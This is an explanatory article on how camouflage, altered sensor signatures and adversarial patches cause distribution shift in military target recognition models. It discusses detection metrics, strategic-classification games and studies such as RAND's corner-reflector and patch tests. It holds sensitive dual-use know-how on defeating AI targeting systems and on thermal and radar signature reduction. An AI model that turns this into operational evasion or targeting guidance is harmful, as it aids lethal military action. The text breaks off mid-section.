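# Adversary-induced distribution shift in military target recognition models

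## What does a target recognition model do, and what is distribution shift?

A target recognition model is a machine-learning model that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and classifies them as, for example, tanks, trucks or people. Armed forces use these models to search drone video and satellite images faster than human analysts could, and to help attack drones find or follow a target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The models learn from examples, and they tend to work well on data that resemble those examples and badly on other data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use. Snow, new terrain and new cameras can all cause it. Adversary-induced shift is distribution shift caused by an enemy who changes what the sensors see.

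### From sensor to operator

Suppose a drone films a road from 500 metres away. Each frame is a grid of numbers that give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. Software then shrinks the frame to the size the model accepts. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on military footage at 640 by 640 pixels. If the drone's camera has a 60-degree field of view, the frame spans about 580 metres at a distance of 500 metres. At 640 pixels across, each pixel covers about 90 centimetres, so a seven-metre truck is about eight pixels long.

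The frame goes to the detector, a neural network that locates and labels objects. Most of the military tests use detectors from one of two families, YOLO and DETR. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") networks predict boxes and class probabilities for the whole image in a single pass. DETR networks use a transformer, an architecture that relates each part of the image to the others, and output a set of objects directly. Both produce a list of objects, each with a box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For the road, the labels and scores might be "truck, 0.83; truck, 0.41; person, 0.12".

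The software then applies a decision threshold. If the developers have set it at 0.5, the first truck appears on the operator's screen and the software discards the other detections, including the second truck, which may be real but half hidden under a tree. The operator confirms or rejects the detections that remain. An operator who sees only those detections can reject a false alarm but cannot recover a target that scored below the threshold. To do that, they would also have to watch the raw video, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

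Ordinary training does not guarantee that the confidence score is an accurate probability. Detections with a score of 0.83 may be correct more or less than 83% of the time, and on unfamiliar images the score can be much too high or much too low.

### What the sensors record

A visible-light camera records reflected light, so it captures colour, texture and shadow but needs daylight or a lamp. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit. A warm engine deck or exhaust stands out at night, but the contrast can vanish around dawn and dusk, when the vehicle and the ground pass through the same temperature. Radar sends out radio waves and records the strength and delay of the echoes. Some radars combine echoes from many points along a flight path into an image, in which a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright spots where metal corners reflect the signal back. Cloud and darkness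 barely affect radar, but the pattern of spots can change a lot when the vehicle turns a few degrees.

An object therefore has a separate signature for each sensor. A coat of paint can transform its visible signature while leaving its radar signature almost unchanged. A model trained on data from one kind of sensor is of little use on another without retraining. Most of the publicly available figures are for visible-light video, although the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025) also mentions AI that processes radar and acoustic data.

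### Learning from labelled examples

To train a target recognition model, people first draw a box around each object in a large number of images and label it. Jules Hurst, in an essay in the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), writes that an initial capability requires thousands of hand-labelled images, ideally with the same resolution, viewpoint and part of the spectrum as the images in the field. Ukraine has a team that annotates combat video continuously. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that Ukraine also opened more than two million hours of drone footage to allied governments and companies in March 2026. People still have to label the objects in raw footage before it can be used as a training set.

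The network then predicts the labels, and an algorithm measures how far the predictions are from the annotators' labels and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the difference. This is repeated many times over the whole collection. The procedure doesn't specify what a tank is, so the network can use any pattern that predicts the label, such as the outline of a turret, the texture of tracks, a shade of green or the ground under the vehicle. If every T-72 tank in the training images stands on the same muddy range, the network can learn to treat mud as evidence of a T-72. Mud will also predict the label in tests if the test images come from that range, so a high test score doesn't show whether the model recognises the tank or relies partly on the mud.

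Hurst illustrates this brittleness with a 2019 paper, which showed that a Google image classifier recognised vehicles on the road but made startling errors when the same vehicles lay on their sides or roofs. Liezenga and colleagues found a milder problem in some of their detectors, which left the gun barrel out of the boxes they drew around tanks. This is roughly what one would expect from networks that had learned to recognise vehicles from city traffic.

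### Counting the errors

Suppose ten enemy trucks are in an area and the model reports eight trucks. Six reports are correct and two are false alarms, so the model misses four real trucks. Recall is the share of real targets that the model reports, here 6/10, or 60%. Precision is the share of the model's reports that are real targets, here 6/8, or 75%. Lowering the threshold without changing the network might produce 14 reports, eight of them correct. Recall would then rise to 80% and precision would fall to 57%.

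Because precision and recall trade off, researchers usually report a measure that covers all thresholds. They plot precision against recall as they lower the threshold, and the area under the curve is the average precision (AP) for one class. An AP of 30% therefore does not mean that the model finds 30% of the targets. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs for all classes. The standard way to judge whether a predicted box is in the right place is to divide the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover together. For mAP@0.5, this ratio must be at least 0.5. The stricter mAP@0.5:0.95 averages the results over ten minimum ratios from 0.5 to 0.95, so imprecise boxes lower the score much more.

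Official figures are seldom reported so carefully. Ukraine's Avengers system marks Russian equipment in drone video. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, it can identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams, which sounds like recall. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reports the same 70% as the "accuracy" that a minister gave for the system. Neither account includes a false-alarm rate, and with 70% recall, the share of reports that are false could be one in ten or nine in ten. The Ukrainian government's Digital State site says Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or low light, but gives no figure for any of these conditions.

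### Three ways for the data to change

Let x be an image and y what it actually shows, such as "enemy tank". P(x) describes how often each kind of image turns up, and P(y) how often each kind of object does. P(y|x) is the probability that an image x shows y. Training a model means estimating P(y|x) from a sample. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) in the field differs from the one the sample was drawn from. The difference can be in P(x), in P(y|x), or in both.

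P(x) changes when, for example, a model trained on summer footage is used in snow. The correct label for a tank is still "tank", and a human expert would easily assign it, so P(y|x) has not changed. But the model must now classify images of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data, and its estimates for them may be poor.

**A change in P(y).** Here the mix of objects changes. Imagine a model that labels 90% of tanks as tanks and also mislabels 5% of trucks as tanks. In a test with 500 tanks and 500 trucks it reports 450 real tanks and 25 false ones, for a precision of 95%. Behind the front it passes over 20 tanks and 980 trucks, and reports 18 real tanks and 49 false ones. Precision is now 27%, although the model handles each individual vehicle exactly as well as before. (Statisticians normally define this case by holding fixed P(x|y), the appearance of each class. By Bayes' rule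 P(y|x) then moves as well, so the categories are less separate than the notation suggests.)

**A change in P(y|x)** means that the same image can now have a different correct label. For example, an army might capture several dozen enemy tanks and put them into service. An image that used to indicate an enemy tank with near certainty now sometimes shows one with a friendly crew. The model's ability to recognize the tank hasn't declined, so a sharper camera would not help. New labels might help, as might information from outside the image, such as the positions of friendly units.

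The cause plays no part in any of these definitions, and an enemy can bring about all three.

Liezenga and colleagues measured how well detectors perform under an ordinary distribution shift, with no adversary involved. They tested detectors trained on public, mostly civilian images on 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway, which showed T-72s, infantry fighting vehicles and howitzers as well as cars and people. The footage was private to their consortium, so no model could have been trained on it. They made the task easier by merging all the classes into "person" and "vehicle". The best model reached an AP of 29.3% under the lenient overlap rule. For small objects seen from the air, no model exceeded 10% under the strict rule.

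They then trained the detectors further on drone footage of Chinese cities. For the medium-sized version of RT-DETR, a DETR model, AP rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial images and fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on images from the ground. The new data moved the model closer to the aerial distribution and further from the ground one. The experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location, since all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from snowy Norway. Some of the low scores also reflect disagreements over gun barrels that would not matter to a soldier. Still, it seems safe to conclude that military recognition needs military training data. This is a problem because the enemy can alter much of the most relevant data.

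### What a monitor is

Once a model is in service, its owners rarely learn promptly what was really there, so they cannot recompute recall each day. Instead they use a monitor, a procedure that checks the model's inputs or outputs for signs of trouble. A monitor has a reference period, a statistic and an alert level. For example, a unit might record the model's detections during its first two weeks and find that the daily average confidence score is 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The software then computes the same average each day and raises an alert if it drops below 0.59, three standard deviations under the reference. An alert level that stays where the unit first set it is called a static threshold. An alert means that the scores are unusual, but finding out whether the model has become worse requires ground truth, which is knowledge of what was there from a source other than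 the model.

### What is in the field

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, reports that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in June 2025. The institute had good reason to be cautious, because footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then veer off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer also said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

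That judgement is now out of date, at least for drones that use AI to assist a pilot. Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026) cites a defence source who said in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. These attack drones have AI-enabled optical tracking. It is harder to establish how much of the recognition the software does. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) relied on Russian military bloggers for its account of the drone's AI. A more direct source, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, said in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that the drones can recognise a type of target and attack it with no operator involved, but that his corps leaves the decision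 to strike to a person.

In many so-called AI drones, the pilot picks the target and the software only keeps the drone on course after the link drops. This is called terminal guidance, and Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, mentions a Ukrainian module that provides it for $300. He also cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%, though this doesn't measure how well they recognize targets. Steckler reports that detectors recognize predefined categories of equipment reasonably well, but the best ones that fit on a drone's own computer perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

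Image-analysis systems are further along, perhaps because they can run on large computers with an analyst present. In Ukraine, drone video goes to an application called Vezha, where Avengers marks possible targets. Staff can then pass them to strike units through Delta, the armed forces' shared digital map. Fixed-wing drones along the front supply more than 50,000 video streams a month. The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, in development since 2017. Steckler quotes an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets Maven's users could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding a large language model raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed and could be the same at almost any level of precision.

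People still confirm targets in most well-documented systems. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all unmanned systems in the Ukraine war still needed at least one human pilot. However, the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian swarm drone in 2025 that reportedly selects its own targets and needs no approval to strike. Reports on the drone give little information about how often it picks the right targets. Human confirmation may not last. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

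## How does shift caused by an enemy differ from natural drift?

Natural drift is distribution shift that nobody causes in order to defeat the model. In a single image, it can be hard to distinguish from shift caused by an enemy, since snow and white paint both turn a green truck white. But snow falls on everything, whatever model is in use, whereas an enemy changes mainly its own equipment, can choose the change that hurts recognition most, and can choose again if the model improves. How far this holds in a real war is less clear, because an army may know almost nothing about the model and may be hiding from people rather than software.

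### Three marks of adversarial drift

The most explicit definition comes from computer security, where attackers disguise spam and malware to get past filters. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, start from concept drift, the usual name in machine learning for a change in the data over time. They treat adversarial drift as a special kind with three marks:

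1. Only the adversary's class changes. Malicious samples look different, while legitimate ones look as they did before.
2. The change depends on the deployed model. The adversary learns how the model behaves and then works out how to get past it, so a different model would have drawn a different change.
3. The change aims to defeat the model, and it counts only if the model's performance drops.

When an enemy causes the shift, its tanks would change in appearance while trees, cows and civilian cars would not. In the notation for distribution shift, P(x|target) changes and P(x|other) stays the same, whereas natural drift such as snow changes both.

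Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate the dependence on the model with a toy example. Legitimate samples have the value 1 on two features and malicious samples have 0 on both. If the filter checks only the first feature, the attacker changes that one and leaves the other at 0. If the filter checks both, the attacker eventually learns to change both, and the malicious sample is then identical to a legitimate one. The stricter filter is harder to evade, but it also draws the more complete disguise. Once the disguise is complete, retraining on the same features can't help, because nothing in them separates the classes any more. (Their own proposal is to keep some features in a hidden second model, which they use to detect attacks.)

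The idea is older than Sethi and Kantardzic's definition. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, objected that methods for handling concept drift assume that changes in the data have nothing to do with the classifier. Their main example was spam, but they also listed aerial surveillance of camouflaged targets as a similar arms race. Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013), in *Approaches to adversarial drift*, later studied the problem in malware. According to a summary by Baqazi, in *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, they counted as adversarial drift both changes that evade the classifier immediately and changes that make later evasion easier. This is broader than Sethi and Kantardzic's definition. If an army displayed misleading vehicles for a month, hoping that the other side would train on them, this would fit the 2013 definition even before the model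 missed any targets.

### The enemy's choice as a game

Dalvi and colleagues describe a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their classifier adds up how much each word in an email raises or lowers the odds that it is spam, and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, which they call the minimum cost camouflage. If those changes cost more than getting the email through is worth, the adversary leaves it unchanged. If the barrel, the tracks and the hot engine all add to a target recognition model's score, a tank crew could likewise look for the lowest-cost combination of cues to hide that brings the score low enough.

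*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) made the order of moves explicit. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant sees it and may then alter the input, at a cost. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. In the paper's opening example, a school treats the number of books in a family's home as a sign of academic promise. The sign stops working once parents learn about it and fill their attics with unread books.

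In the military case, the model's owner leads by putting it into service and the enemy follows. For a vehicle whose unaltered appearance is x, the enemy chooses the appearance x′ that maximises

G · E(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here E(x′) is 1 if the model misses the altered vehicle and 0 if the model reports it, G is the value of evasion to the enemy, and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. Hardt and colleagues label inputs +1 for "accepted" and −1 for "rejected", so moving from rejected to accepted is worth 2. Their Contestant therefore makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

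The leader can anticipate the follower's response and choose a classifier that works well after it, even if that classifier does worse in an ordinary test. Hardt and colleagues proved that a near-optimal choice is easy to compute for some simple kinds of cost, such as when every extra book has a price. For costs in general, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

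The game remains the standard formulation, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses it in nearly the same form. But its basic version assumes that the leader knows how burdensome each change is for the follower and that the follower knows the classifier. Neither is likely in war. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops the assumption about the leader, who must instead deploy one classifier after another and learn from the responses. An army is in a similar position, except that it may miss targets with each classifier it learns from.

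### What aiming is worth

An example shows why it matters whether someone chooses the direction of a change. Suppose a model turns each image into 100 numbers, called features, and computes its score as a weighted sum of them. The weights form a vector w of length 1. The scores of real targets follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, or N(3,1). The model labels as a target every image that scores above 1.355, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so recall is 95%.

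If the features of every target shift by the same vector of length 2, the score changes by 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the shift and w. In 100 dimensions, a random shift is almost at right angles to w, and cos θ is typically about 1/√100, or 0.1, in size, so the score moves by about 0.2. If the score falls, recall drops to about 93%, but it is just as likely that the score rises and recall improves slightly.

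An enemy who knows w can point the whole shift directly opposite to w. Then cos θ is −1, the mean score drops from 3 to 1, and only 36% of targets still score above 1.355.

| Shift of length 2 | Mean score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 95% |
| Random direction, typical upward move | 3.2 | 97% |
| Random direction, typical downward move | 2.8 | 93% |
| Aimed, but the enemy controls only 25 of the 100 features | 2.0 | 74% |
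| Aimed, with control of all features | 1.0 | 36% |

A typical random shift would have to be ten times as long as the fully aimed shift to do as much damage. The factor of ten is the square root of the number of dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that with d dimensions, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest aimed change that alters the label. This holds for classifiers with flat boundaries between classes and extends to boundaries that curve only gently, and the estimates were accurate for the deep networks they tried. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million dimensions, so the factor is about 1,100. The paper also covers attackers who can search for the best change only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor is then √(d/m), which gives the 74% in the table if the weights are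 spread evenly over the features.

The enemy's choice in the Stackelberg game produces the same recall through a different mechanism. Suppose the enemy gains 2 units of utility for each target that evades detection and loses 1 for each point it removes from a target's score. It then lowers every score between 1.355 and 3.355 to just below the threshold. It leaves targets above 3.355 unchanged, and these make up 36% of the total. The model's owner could anticipate this and lower the threshold by two points, to −0.645, which would restore recall to 95%. But if the scores of harmless objects follow N(0,1), the share of them that the model reports would rise from 9% to 74%. Honest applicants in the school example can also buy books, but trees and parked cars don't adapt to look less like tanks, so the false alarms remain.

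The example understates the harm natural drift can do because it treats drift as a random vector. Snow or a new camera angle changes thousands of pixels together, by large amounts, and the combined change may happen to lie close to the direction that most affects the model's output. The calculation shows how much more an enemy can do with a change of a given size, but it doesn't show that natural changes are small.

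A simulation of how an enemy might hide from military AI offers a rough parallel. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on radar images of vehicles. They then digitally added the echo of a corner reflector, a cheap metal device that shows up as a bright spot. Reflectors on the vehicles cut the detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random over the scene left it at 57%. Most of the scattered reflectors presumably landed on empty ground, so the simulation tests the effect of position more than the direction of the shift in feature space.

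### A collapse with no enemy

The best-known example of how bad a natural shift can be comes from the US Air Force. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of a test of an experimental target recognition program. Simpson was then a senior intelligence officer. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but gave its answers with 90% confidence.

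Nobody was hiding the missiles, and Simpson attributed the low accuracy to unsuitable training data. Military Times, which dates the test to 2021, later described the result as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson described a trial with data from a second sensor, not use in the field. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so their effects on accuracy can't be separated. Simpson gave neither the number of images nor a definition of accuracy.

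Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, isolated the effect of viewing angle in a more controlled experiment. It used radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, and gave every version of the network the same amount of training data. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle, where guessing would have scored 2.5%. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, to 39% at 30 degrees and to 26% at 45 degrees.

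Shaya also tested a change of scene. A network trained on vehicles in two simple settings scored 97% on new images from those settings but 23% on images from a factory, a city and a wood. When Shaya blanked out everything except the vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 31%, so the network had been using the background, and the new backgrounds had caused some of its errors.

These natural changes did as much harm as many attackers could, so a large drop in performance is weak evidence that an enemy caused it. Natural drift and enemy-caused shift differ more clearly in how they can be fixed. Shaya's networks did well at any angle for which they had training images, and steep views will look much the same next year, so collecting the missing images largely solves that problem. An enemy, however, may respond to the model's training by changing how its targets look, which would make the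 new images out of date.

### What holds an enemy back

The worked example of aimed shift assumed an enemy who knows the weights and can change any feature. Real enemies know and control much less, but their ignorance alone may protect the model less than its owner would like. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to 73% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who knew everything about the network cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data built a substitute network, altered images to fool the substitute, and used the same images on the original, which cut its accuracy to 18%.

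But this attacker could alter the pixels directly, knew what kind of task the network performed, and could obtain similar photographs. Attackers in the security literature often also get feedback. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised earlier work for assuming perfect knowledge of the classifier and studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to attack. Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker submits samples and observes how the model responds. A spammer can do this with a thousand test emails in an afternoon, but a tank battalion sees only that a drone attacked one vehicle and passed over another, and the reason may have been the model, the pilot, the wind or a local informer.

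Physics is a harder limit on the enemy. Zhang and colleagues put printed patches designed to confuse a detector on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, assuming that the enemy had complete knowledge of the detector. When they inserted the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero for all three models they tested. The printed patches worked only below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera couldn't resolve the pattern from higher up. The enemy doesn't choose the distance or angle from which the other side looks, and the report suggests that patches against distant surveillance aircraft might have to be the size of football fields.

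They add that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would let the model identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, or one frame in a hundred at 30 frames a second. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because neighbouring frames look alike and a patch that works in one is likely to work in the next. The altitude limit also matters less against a small attack drone, which eventually has to come close to its target.

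Disguise also has drawbacks for the enemy. Materials cost money, and Zhang and colleagues think radar-absorbing paint is too expensive to be likely on ground vehicles. Lost function can matter more. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells anything. Similarly, a tank shut in a barn is very hard to recognise from the air but can't fire from there, and a supply truck that moves only in fog delivers less. In the formula, these losses belong in c(x, x′), and because of them the disguise that hides a vehicle best is often not the best choice for the army.

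Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed specifically against AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because older methods of hiding are often cheaper and work better. That seems right for the printed patches they tested, but older methods can also shift the model's data, so the problem remains.

### A net meant for human eyes

Suppose an army hangs nets over its trucks to hide them from human observers, not knowing that the other side searches its video with a recognition model. The model's recall drops. Only the army's vehicles have changed, as Sethi and Kantardzic's definition requires, but the army didn't tailor the nets to the model or intend to defeat it. On a strict reading of the definition, this would be natural drift.

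Camouflage nets that an army hangs over a truck are better counted as adversary-induced shift, because the army hung them to avoid recognition and the truck survives whether a person or a network fails to spot it. Adversary-induced shift then covers any change an enemy makes to avoid or mislead recognition, while adversarial drift covers only changes that depend on the model.

A camouflage net can do real damage even if it wasn't designed to fool the model. People and networks both use outlines, so a net that breaks up a truck's outline for the eye may also push the model's features partly in the harmful direction. In the worked example, if cos θ were −0.5 rather than −1, a shift of length 2 would lower the mean score by one point and recall would fall to 74%. This is far worse than the effect of a typical random shift, and the enemy would need no knowledge of the model to cause it. Conversely,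 Zhang and colleagues designed their patches to defeat a known model, but the patches had no effect from a few hundred feet up.

*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) argues that most opponents pursue their own goals rather than trying to cause as many errors as possible. An army would like the model to mistake its tank for a bush or a civilian lorry. It gains little if the model mistakes the tank for a howitzer, though both mistakes count equally as errors in a test.

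Their experiments suggest that the difference matters in training. Using small photographs, they tested a network trained to resist every possible change of label. It scored 45.5% against an opponent who gained from any error and 69.9%, on average, against opponents who gained from only one particular wrong label for each class. On unaltered images it scored 79.8%, compared with 93.1% for a network with ordinary training, so preparing for an enemy who gains from any error considerably reduces accuracy when no enemy is interfering.

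Even the requirement that only the adversary's class changes has exceptions. An army that sets out decoys to deceive an enemy changes what non-targets look like. A change limited to targets can also have a purpose other than deception, as when an army welds steel cages onto its tanks to protect them from drones.

One difference is where the change occurs. A change of season or sensor alters nearly everything in an image at once, while most of an enemy's changes are confined to its own equipment, whatever the motive. The roads, fields and civilian cars that fill most of the images look the same as before.

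The more important difference is whether the change responds to the model. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) classifies drift by which part of the data-generating process has changed. Thinking about causes in this way suggests a better test than intent, namely whether the change would have happened, or lasted, without the model. Snow plainly would have, and so would the nets at first. But if netted trucks survive more often because the model misses them, other units may copy the nets, and if the model learns to recognize netted trucks, the losses may push the army to try something else. This can happen even if no one in that army has heard of the model, as long as commanders notice which vehicles come back.

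How much an enemy changes the appearance of its vehicles in response to a recognition model has to be determined by observation, and it probably varies with how many of its losses are due to the model. Evidence of such a response would be vehicles changing after the model changed, or changing mainly in the sectors where the model was in use. A photograph of a truck under a net is not enough evidence, because the truck would look the same if the army were hiding only from people.

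## How do camouflage and altered signatures make a model miss a real target?

A target recognition model misses a camouflaged vehicle when the image no longer contains enough of the visual features the model learned to associate with that vehicle. Camouflage can hide the vehicle's distinctive parts, lower its contrast with the background, or cover it with a texture that the model has rarely seen. Someone with access to a similar detector can also compute a pattern that lowers the model's confidence score. In a test on photographs of real military vehicles, branches and nets cut a detector's mean average precision by roughly 30 points. Computed patterns reduce accuracy even more in simulation, but most detectors still found a real car that researchers had wrapped in one.

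### How the score falls

A Leopard 2 and an M1A2 Abrams both have a turret, a long gun, a hull and tracks. A model has to tell them apart by smaller differences, such as the shape of the turret front, which a few branches can hide. Suppose the model gives an uncovered Leopard 2 a score of 0.80 for "Leopard 2" and 0.10 for "M1A2". With the turret front hidden, the scores might be 0.42 and 0.38. If the threshold is 0.5, the software discards both detections and the operator sees nothing, even though the model detected a tank and only failed to distinguish between the two types.

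Lower contrast can cause a miss even when the whole vehicle is in view. The early layers of a detector respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the side of a truck has a brightness of 90 on a scale from 0 to 255, the grass behind it averages 140, and individual grass pixels vary by about 15. The difference at the truck's edge is 50, more than three times the variation in the grass. Paint that raises the truck's brightness to 130 cuts the difference to 10, which is less than the variation in the grass.

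But a straight edge 20 pixels long gives the network 20 noisy measurements of the same difference. If the pixels vary independently, averaging them reduces the variation to 15/√20, or about 3.4, and the difference is again three times the variation. This is one reason to hang a net over a vehicle that already has camouflage paint, since a sagging, irregular net leaves no long straight edge to average along.

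An unfamiliar texture can lower the score even if it makes the vehicle more conspicuous. A soldier who sees a large net in an open field will suspect that something is under it, but a network will associate the net with a vehicle only if its training images included nets over vehicles. Otherwise, training has never adjusted its response to mesh and plastic leaves, and the features it computes from them may resemble those of a hedge or match no class it learned.

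In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) digitally pasted a plain white patch onto aircraft in five photographs, and the detector's mAP fell from almost 100% to 69%. Some of that loss must come from the patch covering parts of the aircraft. Patches computed to mislead the detector cut mAP to about 7%. These patches are an aimed shift restricted to part of the target's surface. Software finds the pattern by measuring how the detector's output responds to small changes in it and keeping those that reduce detection most.

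A real net hides parts, lowers contrast and adds texture all at once, so a test with real nets mostly measures their combined effect.

### Why a cover can defeat one sensor and not another

Paint changes how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, so it can work well against an ordinary camera. It may work less well against a multispectral camera, which records many narrow bands, some in the near infrared. Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly, and a green paint that looks the same to the eye may not. Radar waves are typically centimetres long and pass through a thin coat of paint almost unchanged.

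Paint doesn't cool an engine either, but it can change how hot a surface looks. A thermal camera receives both the radiation that a surface emits and the radiation from the surroundings that it reflects. For a surface at temperature T, in surroundings at temperature S (both in kelvin), the total is proportional to

εT⁴ + (1 − ε)S⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect emitter and close to 0 for polished metal. Take a bare metal panel at 57°C with an emissivity of 0.2, in surroundings at 7°C. It sends out as much radiation as a perfect emitter at 19°C, so against ground at 17°C it nearly disappears. With a coat of paint that raises the emissivity to 0.9, the same panel looks as if it were at 53°C. (A thermal camera records only part of the spectrum, so its readings would differ somewhat.)

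A thermal cover insulates a vehicle, so the cover's outer surface stays close to the temperature of its surroundings. The heat still has to escape, so a running engine and its exhaust remain a problem, and the cover slowly warms up. Because the cover lies on top of the paint, it also changes what an ordinary camera records, but radar passes through most fabrics.

Radar-absorbing nets contain material that turns some of the radar's energy into heat or scatters it away from the receiver. The strength of an echo is proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the object reflects, and R is the distance. A net that removes 90% of the echo therefore reduces the range at which a radar can detect the vehicle only to 56% of the original range, since 0.1^¼ ≈ 0.56. For a model that works on radar images, detection range matters less than whether the vehicle's bright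 spots still stand out from the echoes of the ground and trees.

| Measure | Visible-light camera | Thermal camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage paint | Large effect | Small, unless it changes the emissivity | Almost none |
| Thermal cover | Hides the paint and some of the shape | Large until the cover warms up | Small, unless the fabric contains conducting material |
| Radar-absorbing net | Like an ordinary net | Partial, since it screens some hot surfaces | Large at the wavelengths it was designed for |

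Manufacturers also sell multi-spectral covers, which are meant to work against several sensors at once. A single fabric has to meet more requirements to do this, and a vehicle can't stay fully covered while it drives and shoots.

*Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how much several sensors on one drone can make up for each other's weaknesses. The drone carried a thermal camera, a multispectral camera and a polarisation camera, which records the direction in which light waves vibrate and can help distinguish smooth manufactured surfaces from vegetation. The team collected 3,726 sets of simultaneous images of five types of camouflaged target, including metal and plastic versions of a tank and of a missile vehicle. The targets were small, about 26 to 39 pixels across in the full-size polarisation images. The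 team trained a separate YOLOv5 detector on the data from each camera.

| Input | Recall | Precision | mAP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 52.2% | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Multispectral | 58.6% | 92.3% | 75.7% |
| Polarisation | 61.6% | 91.7% | 77.2% |
| All three, combined by a vote | 70.4% | 89.9% | 82.7% |

The thermal detector missed a metal tank in one scene, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the low emissivity of metal. The multispectral detector raised false alarms in mixed vegetation and woodland. Combining the sensors clearly helped, but the system still missed about 30% of the targets, even though its detectors had been trained on the same types of camouflaged vehicle. The experiment had no uncamouflaged vehicles for comparison, so the targets' small size, rather than camouflage, may have caused some of those misses.

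*CCDNet* (2026), a paper on small targets in infrared images, offers a possible reason for weak thermal results. It reports that recent infrared detectors perform very well in general, but that their designers have paid less attention to targets that blend into the background.

There is less evidence for radar. An absorbing net weakens a vehicle's echo, while the corner reflectors that Zhang and colleagues added to radar images hide the echo behind a brighter one. A reflector one foot (30 cm) wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. But when the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, mAP recovered to 56%, almost its level without reflectors. They also point out that a cluster of bright spots attracts attention and might prompt the other side to send a camera.

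### What branches and nets did to one detector

The most useful public experiment on ordinary camouflage comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained the GroundingDINO detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes. They then tested it on web photographs of real vehicles under real camouflage.

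Photographs of camouflaged vehicles were available for only seven of the 15 classes: three tanks, two self-propelled howitzers, an infantry fighting vehicle and a light reconnaissance vehicle. There were 303 of these photographs, and 190 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles from the same seven classes served as the reference. Each score is the mean mAP@0.5:0.95 over three training runs.

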